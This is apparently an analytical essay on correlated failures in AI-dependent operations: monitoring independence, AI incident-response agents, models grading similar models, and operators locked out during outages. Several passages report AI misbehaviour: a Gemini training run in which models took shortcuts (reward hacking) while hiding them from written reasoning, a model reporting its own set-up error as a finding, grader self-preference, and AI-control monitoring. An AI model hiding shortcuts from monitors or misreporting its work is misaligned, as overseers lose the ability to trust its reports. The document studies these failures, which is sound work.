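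Looking for a particular symptom takes far less effort. If 0.8% of English answers contained stray Thai characters, checking about 375 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the second bug. But somebody has to think of the symptom first. In July 2026, LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many model providers, dealt with a fault that made sessions lose their cache, the text that a provider stores to avoid processing it again. The fault showed up only in the count of tokens read from the cache, which LiteLLM had not been monitoring. It has since added tests that run against the live services and fail if a session loses its cache in this way.

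Test questions also have to take the same route as users' requests. Questions sent to Anthropic's plain model service would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. Many staff were not using the public build of Claude Code, and two unrelated changes made the bug that discarded reasoning hard to reproduce. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credited users' reports with ultimately allowing it to find and fix the problems, as it had the previous September. It said more of its staff would use the exact public build.

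User reports are largely independent because users judge the finished answer without the provider's measuring equipment. They are also slow and hard to interpret. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) found users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and several had cancelled their subscriptions. User reports also depend on someone reading the answer, which may not happen when one program calls a model on behalf of another. A second model can check many more answers than people can, but it may share the first one's faults. For the retailer, user reports would be much less independent if customers could complain only to the assistant that gave the bad answer.

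### What separate monitoring costs

Engineers can reasonably object that separate monitoring is expensive and less informative. Airbnb's main system takes in 50 million measurements a second and stores 2.5 petabytes of them, according to Kumar's *Building a fault-tolerant metrics storage system at Airbnb*. Outside vendors charge by data volume, so keeping a complete second copy with one would be expensive. A cheap probe can show that a service has stopped answering, but not which of its thousands of parts is responsible.

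Detection, however, needs much less data than diagnosis. Airbnb's *From vendors to vanguard* makes the related point that collecting more data doesn't automatically speed up fault detection. Suppose shared causes disable a firm's main monitoring in 30% of incidents, and a crude outside probe misses 20% of incidents for unrelated reasons. Together they would miss about 6%. A second full copy of the main monitoring on the same infrastructure would still miss about 30% and cost far more than the probe.

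The retailer could therefore keep its grading model and add a probe on another cloud that sends a few dozen fixed questions and runs a plain comparison of the answers. It would also need an alarm for missing grades and a way for customers to reach a person. These measures would catch an outage at P and some large declines in quality, but a fault in 0.8% of requests would probably go undetected for weeks. Engineers would also still have to do most of the diagnosis. At Datadog, engineers identified the failure in the Kubernetes clusters 72 minutes after the first pages went out.

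## AI agents that diagnose and repair incidents

Diagnosis took up much of Datadog's 2023 outage, and some companies now use AI models for part of that work. An incident-response agent can save a lot of time, but it makes recovery depend on a model and everything the model needs to run.

### From alert to repair

The agent starts with an alert and written instructions about how the system works. The model writes a query, and other software runs it against the logs or measurements and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next query. Eventually it proposes a cause and a fix. Either the agent or an engineer makes the change, and the agent repeats some of its queries to see whether the errors have stopped.

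Google's site reliability engineering (SRE) teams, which keep its services running, have built AI Operator, an agent that diagnoses and repairs incidents. According to the white paper *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, the agent investigates several possible causes in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. After a fix, it waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert hasn't cleared. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of its work.

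AI Operator can't change Google's systems directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate control program, which does a trial run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting changes. Engineers must approve fixes for critical operations and any other fix that the control program rates as too risky. Otherwise, AI Operator can fix minor incidents on its own. These checks can block a destructive change, but they would probably allow a safe fix for the wrong problem, such as adding servers that a service doesn't need.

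Anthropic uses Claude as first responder for its CI/CD system, which tests and releases code changes. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when a colleague told the on-call engineer that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch that activates code without a new release. It said the flag was safe to turn off. The colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

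Fixed rules trigger the alerts in this system. Claude suggests rules for new services. It also reads each alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. Anthropic describes the alerting as deterministic and the paging as partly deterministic. If Claude were down, alerts would still fire, but any that relied on Claude to page somebody could go unnoticed.

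### What the agent needs

Anthropic's CI/CD agent depends on at least five things:

| Dependency | In Anthropic's setup | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic itself | No investigation |
| Connectors, the software that links the model to other tools | Links to Grafana, a log store, PagerDuty, GitHub, Kubernetes and Slack | The model runs but can't see part of the system |
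| Chat service | Slack | Engineers can't call the agent or read its findings |
| Credentials | A service account that an administrator set up | Other systems refuse its queries |
| Instructions and memory | Files in a GitHub repository | The agent works without the team's procedures or past lessons |

The agent depends on some of the systems it investigates. If GitHub goes down, Anthropic's agent may lose its instructions as well as its view of recent code changes. Claude most often proposes a code change, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Every code change at Anthropic has to pass the CI checks. A fix for broken CI checks may therefore be blocked by those same checks, unless engineers can bypass them. Turning off a feature flag can avoid this because it needs no new build.

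Microsoft runs each customer's Azure SRE Agent in a single region (a group of data centres in one area), but the agent can manage systems in other regions. A customer could therefore run the agent in a different region from the systems it manages, so that one regional outage would be less likely to stop both. The agent also needs its own login identity, which Microsoft creates during setup along with a store for the agent's activity logs.

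Google's agents run largely on Google's own products. *AI in SRE*, a shorter post by Malesevic and Heiser with the same title as the white paper, lists the Gemini models, Google's databases and the company's standard monitoring and API infrastructure. Malesevic and Heiser require every agent to have an automated or manual backup and want business continuity plans to cover AI failures. They also see no need to replace ordinary automation that already works, which limits the number of repairs that depend on a model.

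### Speed and coverage

Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running, has consulted Claude before the monitoring dashboards since about January 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London that March, Palcuie called Claude superhuman at gathering evidence because it can query many systems at once and read thousands of lines of logs without getting bored.

On 31 December 2025, Anthropic's servers were returning a growing number of errors for Claude Opus 4.5. Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate, using a file of instructions that explained how a request travels through the company's systems. Claude traced the errors to code that processes images and found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts that had all started sending them that night. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created with the same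 email template, and most of the batch had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and would not have paged the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

In this case Claude was diagnosing its own service, which it could do because the service was still answering other requests.

Agents can also help people who don't yet know a system well. In another incident, a colleague of Palcuie's with two or three months on the team and no on-call training had Claude read the logs of a crashing program. Claude found the file and line number before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the same logs.

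Anthropic's CI/CD agent takes a median of 14 minutes to produce a first analysis, and its quickest reports identify the cause within four. The company doesn't give a comparable figure for engineers working alone. Google has better evidence because it ran a controlled comparison. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. They also report a reduction of about 44% from a tool that gathers the relevant graphs and records for each incident, but this figure covers only the incidents the tool supports, and they don't explain how they measured it.

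The white paper also describes Detectr, another Google tool, which uses Gemini to group complaints from social media, support tickets and forums into possible outages. Detectr can find faults that no alert rule covers, and Google says it has saved customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but the paper doesn't report how often its diagnoses were right.

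### When the agent's model is unavailable

On 27 March 2026, Anthropic began investigating errors in its Opus 4.6 model at 06:59 UTC and reported at 13:34 that it had dealt with the main problem. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that Sonnet 4.6 also had errors for part of that time, so an agent that switched from Opus to Sonnet might still have run into errors.

Even a partial outage can stop an agent, because an investigation takes many steps. In the tests reported in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents ran about 19 to 28 commands to inspect a system before they first tried to fix it. Suppose an agent makes 25 calls to a model and a quarter of all calls fail, as they did on OpenAI's API at the peak of its June 2025 outage. If failures are independent and the agent never retries, it has less than a 0.1% chance of finishing. With up to three retries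 per call, the chance rises to about 91%, but the investigation takes longer and the retries add load to a provider that is already having problems.

The incident-management company incident.io reported in *Degraded performance with @incident chat* (2025) that an overloaded model provider caused intermittent errors in its AI assistant on 20 November 2025. The assistant writes summaries and drafts updates for engineers during incidents. The product's ordinary typed commands still worked, so customers could continue managing their incidents without the assistant. The company did not report that any recovery took longer.

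An agent may also depend on a second model that its users have forgotten about. In early September 2026, an anonymous Hacker News commenter reported that Claude Code stopped working during an outage of Anthropic's Sonnet model because its automatic mode uses Sonnet to check whether each command is safe to run. A responder using a different Claude model to investigate an incident could therefore have been stuck too.

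Most public evidence that a missing AI responder has delayed a recovery is testimony. In October 2026, incident.io, which sells tools for managing incidents, advertised the webinar *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?* with an engineer from the travel company Skyscanner. The notice warned of incidents that "nobody has a runbook for" (a runbook is a written procedure for dealing with a fault), but it contained no data. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude without Claude's help when it is down, but the talk did not compare how long repairs take with and without it. The risk follows from how these systems work, but its size is unknown.

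Some products let customers choose another model provider. Microsoft's agent used only OpenAI models until April 2026, when the company added Anthropic's (dchelupati, 2026, *Azure SRE Agent now supports multiple model providers, including Anthropic Claude*). Microsoft says a change of provider takes effect from the next conversation, so a responder who switches during an incident may have to start the investigation again.

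### When the model is giving worse answers

A decline in quality is harder to deal with than an outage because the agent continues to produce plausible reports. During Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025, an engineer who used Claude Code to investigate the resulting complaints could have had requests sent to a misconfigured server. Long investigations also give a slightly worse model more chances to make a mistake that it doesn't correct.

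Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, which Willison quotes, that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. That rules out a deliberate reduction at one provider, but a bug that appears under heavy load could still make an agent worse when an outage sends more traffic to its provider.

An engineer can partly guard against this by checking the agent's evidence. Google's alert-analysis tool links each finding to the original data, so an engineer can open the graph or log and see whether it supports the conclusion. Checking the links doesn't help much when a weakened model has failed to look for relevant evidence.

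### Confident wrong answers

An agent can also be wrong when its model is working normally. Palcuie's example involves the KV cache, where servers store intermediate results because each token a language model writes depends on all the earlier ones. If the servers lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again from the beginning, which takes computing power that Anthropic hasn't set aside.

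On Palcuie's graphs of these incidents, requests roughly double when the errors appear. Claude mistakes this for a surge in demand and recommends adding servers, when the real problem is the lost cache. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding an explanation to Claude's standing instructions fixes this mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in other incidents. A new engineer would probably believe Claude's explanation, and the team would lose time on it. This is a large part of why Palcuie told the audience that Claude can't yet take over on-call work.

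Agents make similar mistakes on benchmarks. SREGym runs real software on a cluster of machines, breaks it in one of 90 ways, and tests whether an agent can diagnose and repair it. Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model had the highest diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and Stratus, a specialised agent using the same model, had the highest repair rate, 78.5%. When SREGym added brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell to 62.6%.

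Clark and colleagues found that every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit its existing explanation. Unfamiliar faults were especially difficult. In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data, but in every run the researchers describe, the agents blamed the application's error handling and never suggested examining the disk.

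Agents sometimes repair an incident even after misdiagnosing it. Depending on the agent and the conditions, 22% to 62% of repairs succeeded after an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual fix, while others tried again when their first fix failed. A cleared alert therefore doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault, which may come back.

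Correct answers can also rest on too little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 language models on two applications. In 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it. An engineer who has to approve a fix would have trouble telling such an answer from a confident mistake.

Agents perform much worse when several things break at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time, and gave agents partial credit for grouping the alerts, locating the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average. The repair test was harsh because each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes and the agents ran only once every two minutes. In one run, Claude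 Code chose the right remedy after three unsuccessful attempts, but the fault expired before the repair could take effect.

A runbook program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model came second, with 33.5 points. The winner also used fixed rules to group alerts and called a model only once in each two-minute round. Another method, when run with one of the two models tested, left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing would have. SREGym and SRE-Marathon both tested models weaker than the best ones now available, and Tian and colleagues also limited each run to less than $8, so current agents would probably score higher. But a rule-based program that comes close to the best agent is a sensible backup, since it would still run if the model provider went down.

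The Surfing Complexity blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that a single agent will never fully escape fixation, the habit of pursuing one explanation for too long. People fixate too, and teams counter it by having members with different knowledge question each other. Anthropic's CI/CD agent starts several subagents that follow different leads in parallel. This should help if the first lead is wrong, but subagents that all use the same model may misread a graph in the same way.

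A mistake can also carry over into later incidents. Anthropic's CI/CD agent automatically adds the cause of each resolved incident to a file of lessons, which it reads at the start of every investigation. If it records the wrong cause, the next investigation may start with the wrong hypothesis. Palcuie has seen unchecked incident reports spread errors through a company. When Claude drafts these reports for Palcuie's team, it marks anything it is unsure about, and the team treats a report as unofficial until people have resolved every mark. This can only catch errors in statements that Claude was unsure about.

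### Losing the ability to work without the agent

A firm can also come to depend on an agent gradually, as its engineers get less practice diagnosing faults. Palcuie worries that experienced responders will lose skills they learned from past failures, while junior engineers will miss the easier incidents that used to train them. They might then face a major outage with little idea how to respond. Engineers may also have less reason to fix underlying faults if an agent handles the alerts that would have woken them.

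Papapanagiotou and three colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their white paper. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth of Google's systems, and they want engineers to design safeguards and judge agents' work instead. But two of those colleagues, Malesevic and Heiser, also require each agent to have an automated or manual backup, and a manual backup needs people who can still do the work. Neither Palcuie nor the Google team gives measurements of how quickly these skills decline.

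Suppose engineers who regularly handle incidents take 60 minutes to mitigate one, and an agent cuts this by 44% to about 34 minutes but is unavailable in 30% of incidents. Average mitigation time still falls unless the engineers get so out of practice that they take more than about 122 minutes without the agent, roughly twice as long as before. If the agent saves only 10%, the threshold falls to 74 minutes, so a fairly small loss of skill would cancel the benefit. This average also weights all incidents equally, although a failure that disables the agent may be larger than usual and affect more of the firm's customers.

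Going back to manual work gets harder as the amount of code grows. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and the company considers AI-run continuous integration the only way to keep up. Google expects AI to help it write up to four times as much code. Even engineers who keep all their skills may therefore understand less of the system they have to repair.

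A firm could keep its engineers in practice by having them handle some routine incidents without the agent. In the 44% example, doing this for one in ten of the incidents in which the agent is available would add less than three minutes to their average length.

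## Checking a model with the same or a similar model

Anthropic's subagents can misread a graph in the same way because they all run on one model. Two models from different companies can also make the same mistake, even if they share no server, cloud or login system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, attributes this to companies training on overlapping public text, building some models from others, and using many of the same tests. It concludes that a different company's name on a model is weak evidence that the model is independent. If the furniture retailer moved its grader to a second provider, the grader would keep running when P went down, but it might still approve the same bad answers.

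### What two monitors miss together

Suppose the retailer has two monitors that each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 1% of faults will get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, 6% will get past both.

Testing each monitor separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still catches 90% of faults. The second monitor misses only about 4% of the faults that the first one catches, so it is most reliable on faults where the retailer doesn't need a second check.

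Researchers often express this overlap as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same faults. When each monitor misses a fraction m of faults:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

In the example, r is about 0.56.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

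On average, two models agreed on 60% of these questions on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed on a third on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most questions have more options. Agreement was higher when two models shared a developer (by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face) or an underlying architecture (by about 8). More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they shared neither.

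One pair of models on Helm came from Google and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If the retailer had used one to grade the other, it would have had almost no protection.

A grader may check an assistant's answer by working out its own and comparing the two. If both are wrong, it will approve the assistant's answer only when the two match. Kim and colleagues tested judges that worked this way and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. A grader weaker than the assistant could therefore raise false alarms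 about some of the assistant's best answers.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models on all the questions, which meant adjusting for agreement by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% without being similar at all. An older measure, called error consistency, subtracts this:

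k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The retailer's two monitors both catch 86% of faults and both miss 6%, so they agree on 92%. That makes k equal to (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which has the same form but counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that rank different options first by a small margin still count as fairly similar. It calculates chance agreement by assuming that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

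Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

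Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Goel and colleagues consider this trend a safety concern because people may rely more on AI checks as mistakes get harder to find.

But better models also make fewer mistakes overall, so they may still have fewer in common. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% of faults will get past both. If each misses 1% and the correlation is 0.9, 0.9% will get past both. The second pair is much safer, but one of its monitors alone would be nearly as good.

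Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models now well behind the best ones. Neither tested whether models misread the same logs or miss the same faults in a running service.

### Adding more models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in models' forecasting errors. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

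*Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. With these correlations, 7.0% of faults would get past both of the retailer's monitors if the monitors came from the same family, and 5.8% if they came from different families. Changing families would help, but 5.8% is still far above the 1% that would get past two independent monitors. Together, the 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

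A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a majority could easily outvote the models that answered correctly.

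A buyer may not be able to find models that differ much more than these. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity to exploit.

### Models that favour their own work

A grader may also overrate its own answers, a bias that researchers call self-preference. It's hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier studies the bias persisted after researchers accounted for quality, and extended to other models in the same family. The cause is uncertain. Models may recognise their own text, prefer familiar text, or write in the style they rate highly.

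Newer models have the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

A model can also misinterpret its own errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about those models instead of a flaw in its own set-up. An agent that wrote a faulty probe could similarly conclude that the service was down.

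*The Quiet Bundling*, a Substack post, offers some evidence against self-preference. It describes an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude and Codex, graded 25 pieces of Python code randomly labelled as written by Claude, Codex or a human, or with no author given. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code labelled as its own company's. Because the labels were random, the experiment tested only whether agents favour their company's name, and they may still favour code they wrote themselves.

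*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that judges became more accurate when researchers altered the text to disguise its authorship, though some alterations didn't help. It also found that stronger models are better judges overall but lose more accuracy on questions they got wrong themselves. A strong model may therefore grade other models' work well but its own poorly.

### When models write both the product and its safeguards

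Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. At that level, a model probably also writes many of the tests, alert rules and rollback scripts that protect the product.

Suppose the retailer asks a model to add a rule that staff must approve any refund above $100. The refund system records amounts in dollars, but the model treats them as cents and sets the limit at 10,000. It then writes a test, which confirms that the code blocks a refund of 10,001, and an alert with the same threshold. A second model reviews the change, also treats the amounts as cents, and approves it. The assistant can now issue refunds of up to $10,000 without approval. Neither the test nor the alert will reveal the error, but an accountant comparing refunds with orders would notice it.

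Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses AI to review all its code. After two global outages in late 2025, it collected its engineering standards in a set of rules called the Codex. Engineers with the relevant expertise propose the standards. AI reviewers flag code that may break the rules, and flagged code gets an extra manual review. AI agents also apply the Codex at other stages, from design to incident analysis. Cloudflare says that enforcing these rules earlier would have stopped the code behind both outages from being merged.

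Written rules help with blind spots because they describe dangers the reviewing model might otherwise miss. But the extra manual review happens only if the model flags the code. If the model misses a violation, an agent that later investigates the resulting incident may miss it too.

Some of the rules can be enforced without a model. One bans `.unwrap()`, a command that crashes a program when an unexpected error occurs, everywhere except in tests and build scripts. A simple program that searches the code could enforce this and would give the same result every time. Another rule requires services to check that the systems they rely on are in an expected state. Enforcing that one takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as expected.

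Companies can use different models to write and review code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson found a similar shortfall 40 years earlier in programs that vote on a result. The models also work from the same specification, so if it is wrong, they may all check the code against the wrong requirement.

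Mistakes can also spread from one model to the next. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* points out that models increasingly read each other's code and messages, so their shared biases can compound. In the refund example, a code comment that labels the amounts as cents would make the reviewer more likely to repeat the error.

### Training that changes the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers or other models can read it to look for signs of trouble. Training can affect this evidence along with the model's behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.)

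Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. It also reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects real shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

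In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model that people use.

An engineer who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. During an incident, the same mistake could lead a team to choose the later version as the last known good one. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions.

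Training can have this effect without anyone penalising the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models, using a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. With this penalty, the model learned to take shortcuts while its written reasoning described actually solving the problem. Dragan and Popa present Google's case as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning, but the open-model result suggests that this precaution won't always be enough.

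### What the remedies cost

A monitor from a different model family protects the retailer against faults in one company's servers, such as Anthropic's three bugs in 2025. It gives less protection against mistakes that come from similar training, and choosing a weaker model for variety can cancel the benefit. Suppose the retailer replaces its second monitor with one that misses 30% of faults but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first. About 5.7% of faults would then get past both monitors, hardly better than the original 6%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes more generally that a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors.

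Researchers in AI control, who plan for the possibility that a capable model works against its operators, propose having a separate, more trusted model monitor it. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) tested groups of such monitors and found that errors differed most among weak monitors, which detect little, and were more similar among competent ones. Groups chosen for their different errors did no better than groups of the most skilled monitors, and neither beat the best single monitor.

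The retailer also has to decide what to do when its monitors disagree. If it requires both to raise an alarm, it will miss 14% of faults, compared with 10% for one monitor alone. If it acts on either alarm, it will miss 6% but get more false alarms. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are faulty, and each monitor wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Acting on either alarm would catch four more faults a day than using one monitor, but would add up to 198 false alarms.

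A crude check that uses no model could do better than a second model, just as a simple outside probe can add more than a second copy of the main monitoring. If a fixed rule misses half of all faults, independently of the first monitor, the two together will miss 5%, compared with 6% for the two models. The retailer could, for example, cap total refunds per day or compare the refund ledger with the order database. A rule catches only the kinds of fault somebody anticipated, and a tight refund cap would block some legitimate refunds. If a model writes the rule, the rule may contain the model's own mistake, as the refund alert did.

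People can catch faults that neither models nor rules detect, but reading conversations at random is slow. With six undetected faults a day, an employee who reads 200 of the conversations that both monitors approved has about a 12% chance of finding one.

The retailer may make better use of that time by measuring how often both monitors miss the same faults. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against correct answers for each model that it grades. The retailer could collect 200 faults from customers' complaints, or plant some itself, and run both monitors on them. The first would miss about 20. If the second missed about 12 of those 20 instead of about two, it would be adding little protection. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever a provider updated either model, and the result would cover only the kinds of fault that customers or staff had noticed.

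## Operators locked out of the system they must repair

Better monitoring helps only if responders can act on what they find. The furniture retailer's engineers could always reach their own systems, because its login system and databases didn't use the model provider. During major outages, engineers at Facebook and Cloudflare lost some or all of that access, as did engineers at OpenAI who already knew what they needed to fix.

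### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and decides which machine, or node, runs each program. Engineers add and remove programs by sending commands to its API servers, which are part of the control plane.

That afternoon, OpenAI installed a telemetry service to collect measurements and give its engineers a better view of the control plane. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service's configuration made every node carry out expensive operations on the API servers, and the cost of each operation grew with the size of the cluster. Total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a cluster of 5,000 nodes would have had about 2,500 times the load of a cluster of 100.

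Telemetry services often cause this problem, as Mauskop of the cloud host Render explains in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (2024). Each copy of the service may request a list of the programs on its own node. Kubernetes doesn't index programs by node, so it may have to read the list for the whole cluster and discard most of it.

OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before and seen no problems, because the overload occurred only above a certain cluster size. Engineers had also checked how much memory and processing power the service used in every cluster, but not the load on the API servers.

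Stored network addresses then hid the damage. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and each node stores recent answers temporarily. When the control plane failed, services kept working with these stored answers, which expired over the next 20 minutes. The rollout ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and customers were first affected at 3:16, four minutes before it ended. (OpenAI also gives 3:12 as the time of deployment, without explaining the difference.) Once the stored answers expired, nodes had to look up addresses again, which added to the load on the control plane.

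OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts at 3:13, and engineers identified the cause three minutes later. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but the command had to go through the overloaded API servers, and OpenAI had no emergency way to reach those servers.

Engineers tried three workarounds at once:

- They made the clusters smaller, which reduced the total load on the API servers.
- They blocked network access to Kubernetes's administrative interfaces, so that new expensive requests couldn't arrive while the servers recovered.
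- They gave the API servers more resources to work through the waiting requests, so that the command to remove the service could get through.

Together, these let the engineers back into some of the control planes, where they removed the service. They also moved traffic to healthy clusters. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) points out that improvised repairs like these can make an outage worse. Mauskop's analysis suggests how that could have happened here. OpenAI wrote that DNS needs the API server to look up addresses, but Mauskop says this isn't quite right, because a running DNS server can answer from memory and needs the API server only when it starts.

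Kubernetes's standard set-up tool puts DNS servers on the control plane's machines, and Mauskop guesses that OpenAI's layout was similar. If so, giving the API servers more resources may have meant restarting those machines, and the DNS servers would then have been unable to start again. The initial overload could also have restarted the DNS servers without any action by the engineers. Render made the mistake of rebooting control-plane machines during an overload in January 2022, and programs that had been running normally began to fail.

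### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook (now Meta) connects its data centres through a private network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the entire network. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Facebook (2021).

The company's DNS servers were in smaller facilities that connect the backbone to the internet. They advertised their addresses to other networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If a DNS server couldn't contact the data centres, it withdrew its advertisement. This is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But this time every facility had lost the backbone, so all the DNS servers withdrew their advertisements and became unreachable, even though they were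 still running.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way because the network was down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had stopped working without DNS. Their out-of-band access, which is supposed to work when the normal network doesn't, had also failed, for reasons Facebook doesn't explain.

Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The company makes these buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even with physical access, so security procedures delayed the engineers further before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* mentions news reports that engineers couldn't get into the buildings, but Facebook's own account describes only a delay.

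Facebook didn't publish a timeline, but Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe what Cloudflare saw from outside. Facebook's routes began changing at about 15:40 UTC, its network became active again at about 21:00, and the name facebook.com worked again at 21:20. In a later conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, Richard (2022) put the whole outage at about six hours.

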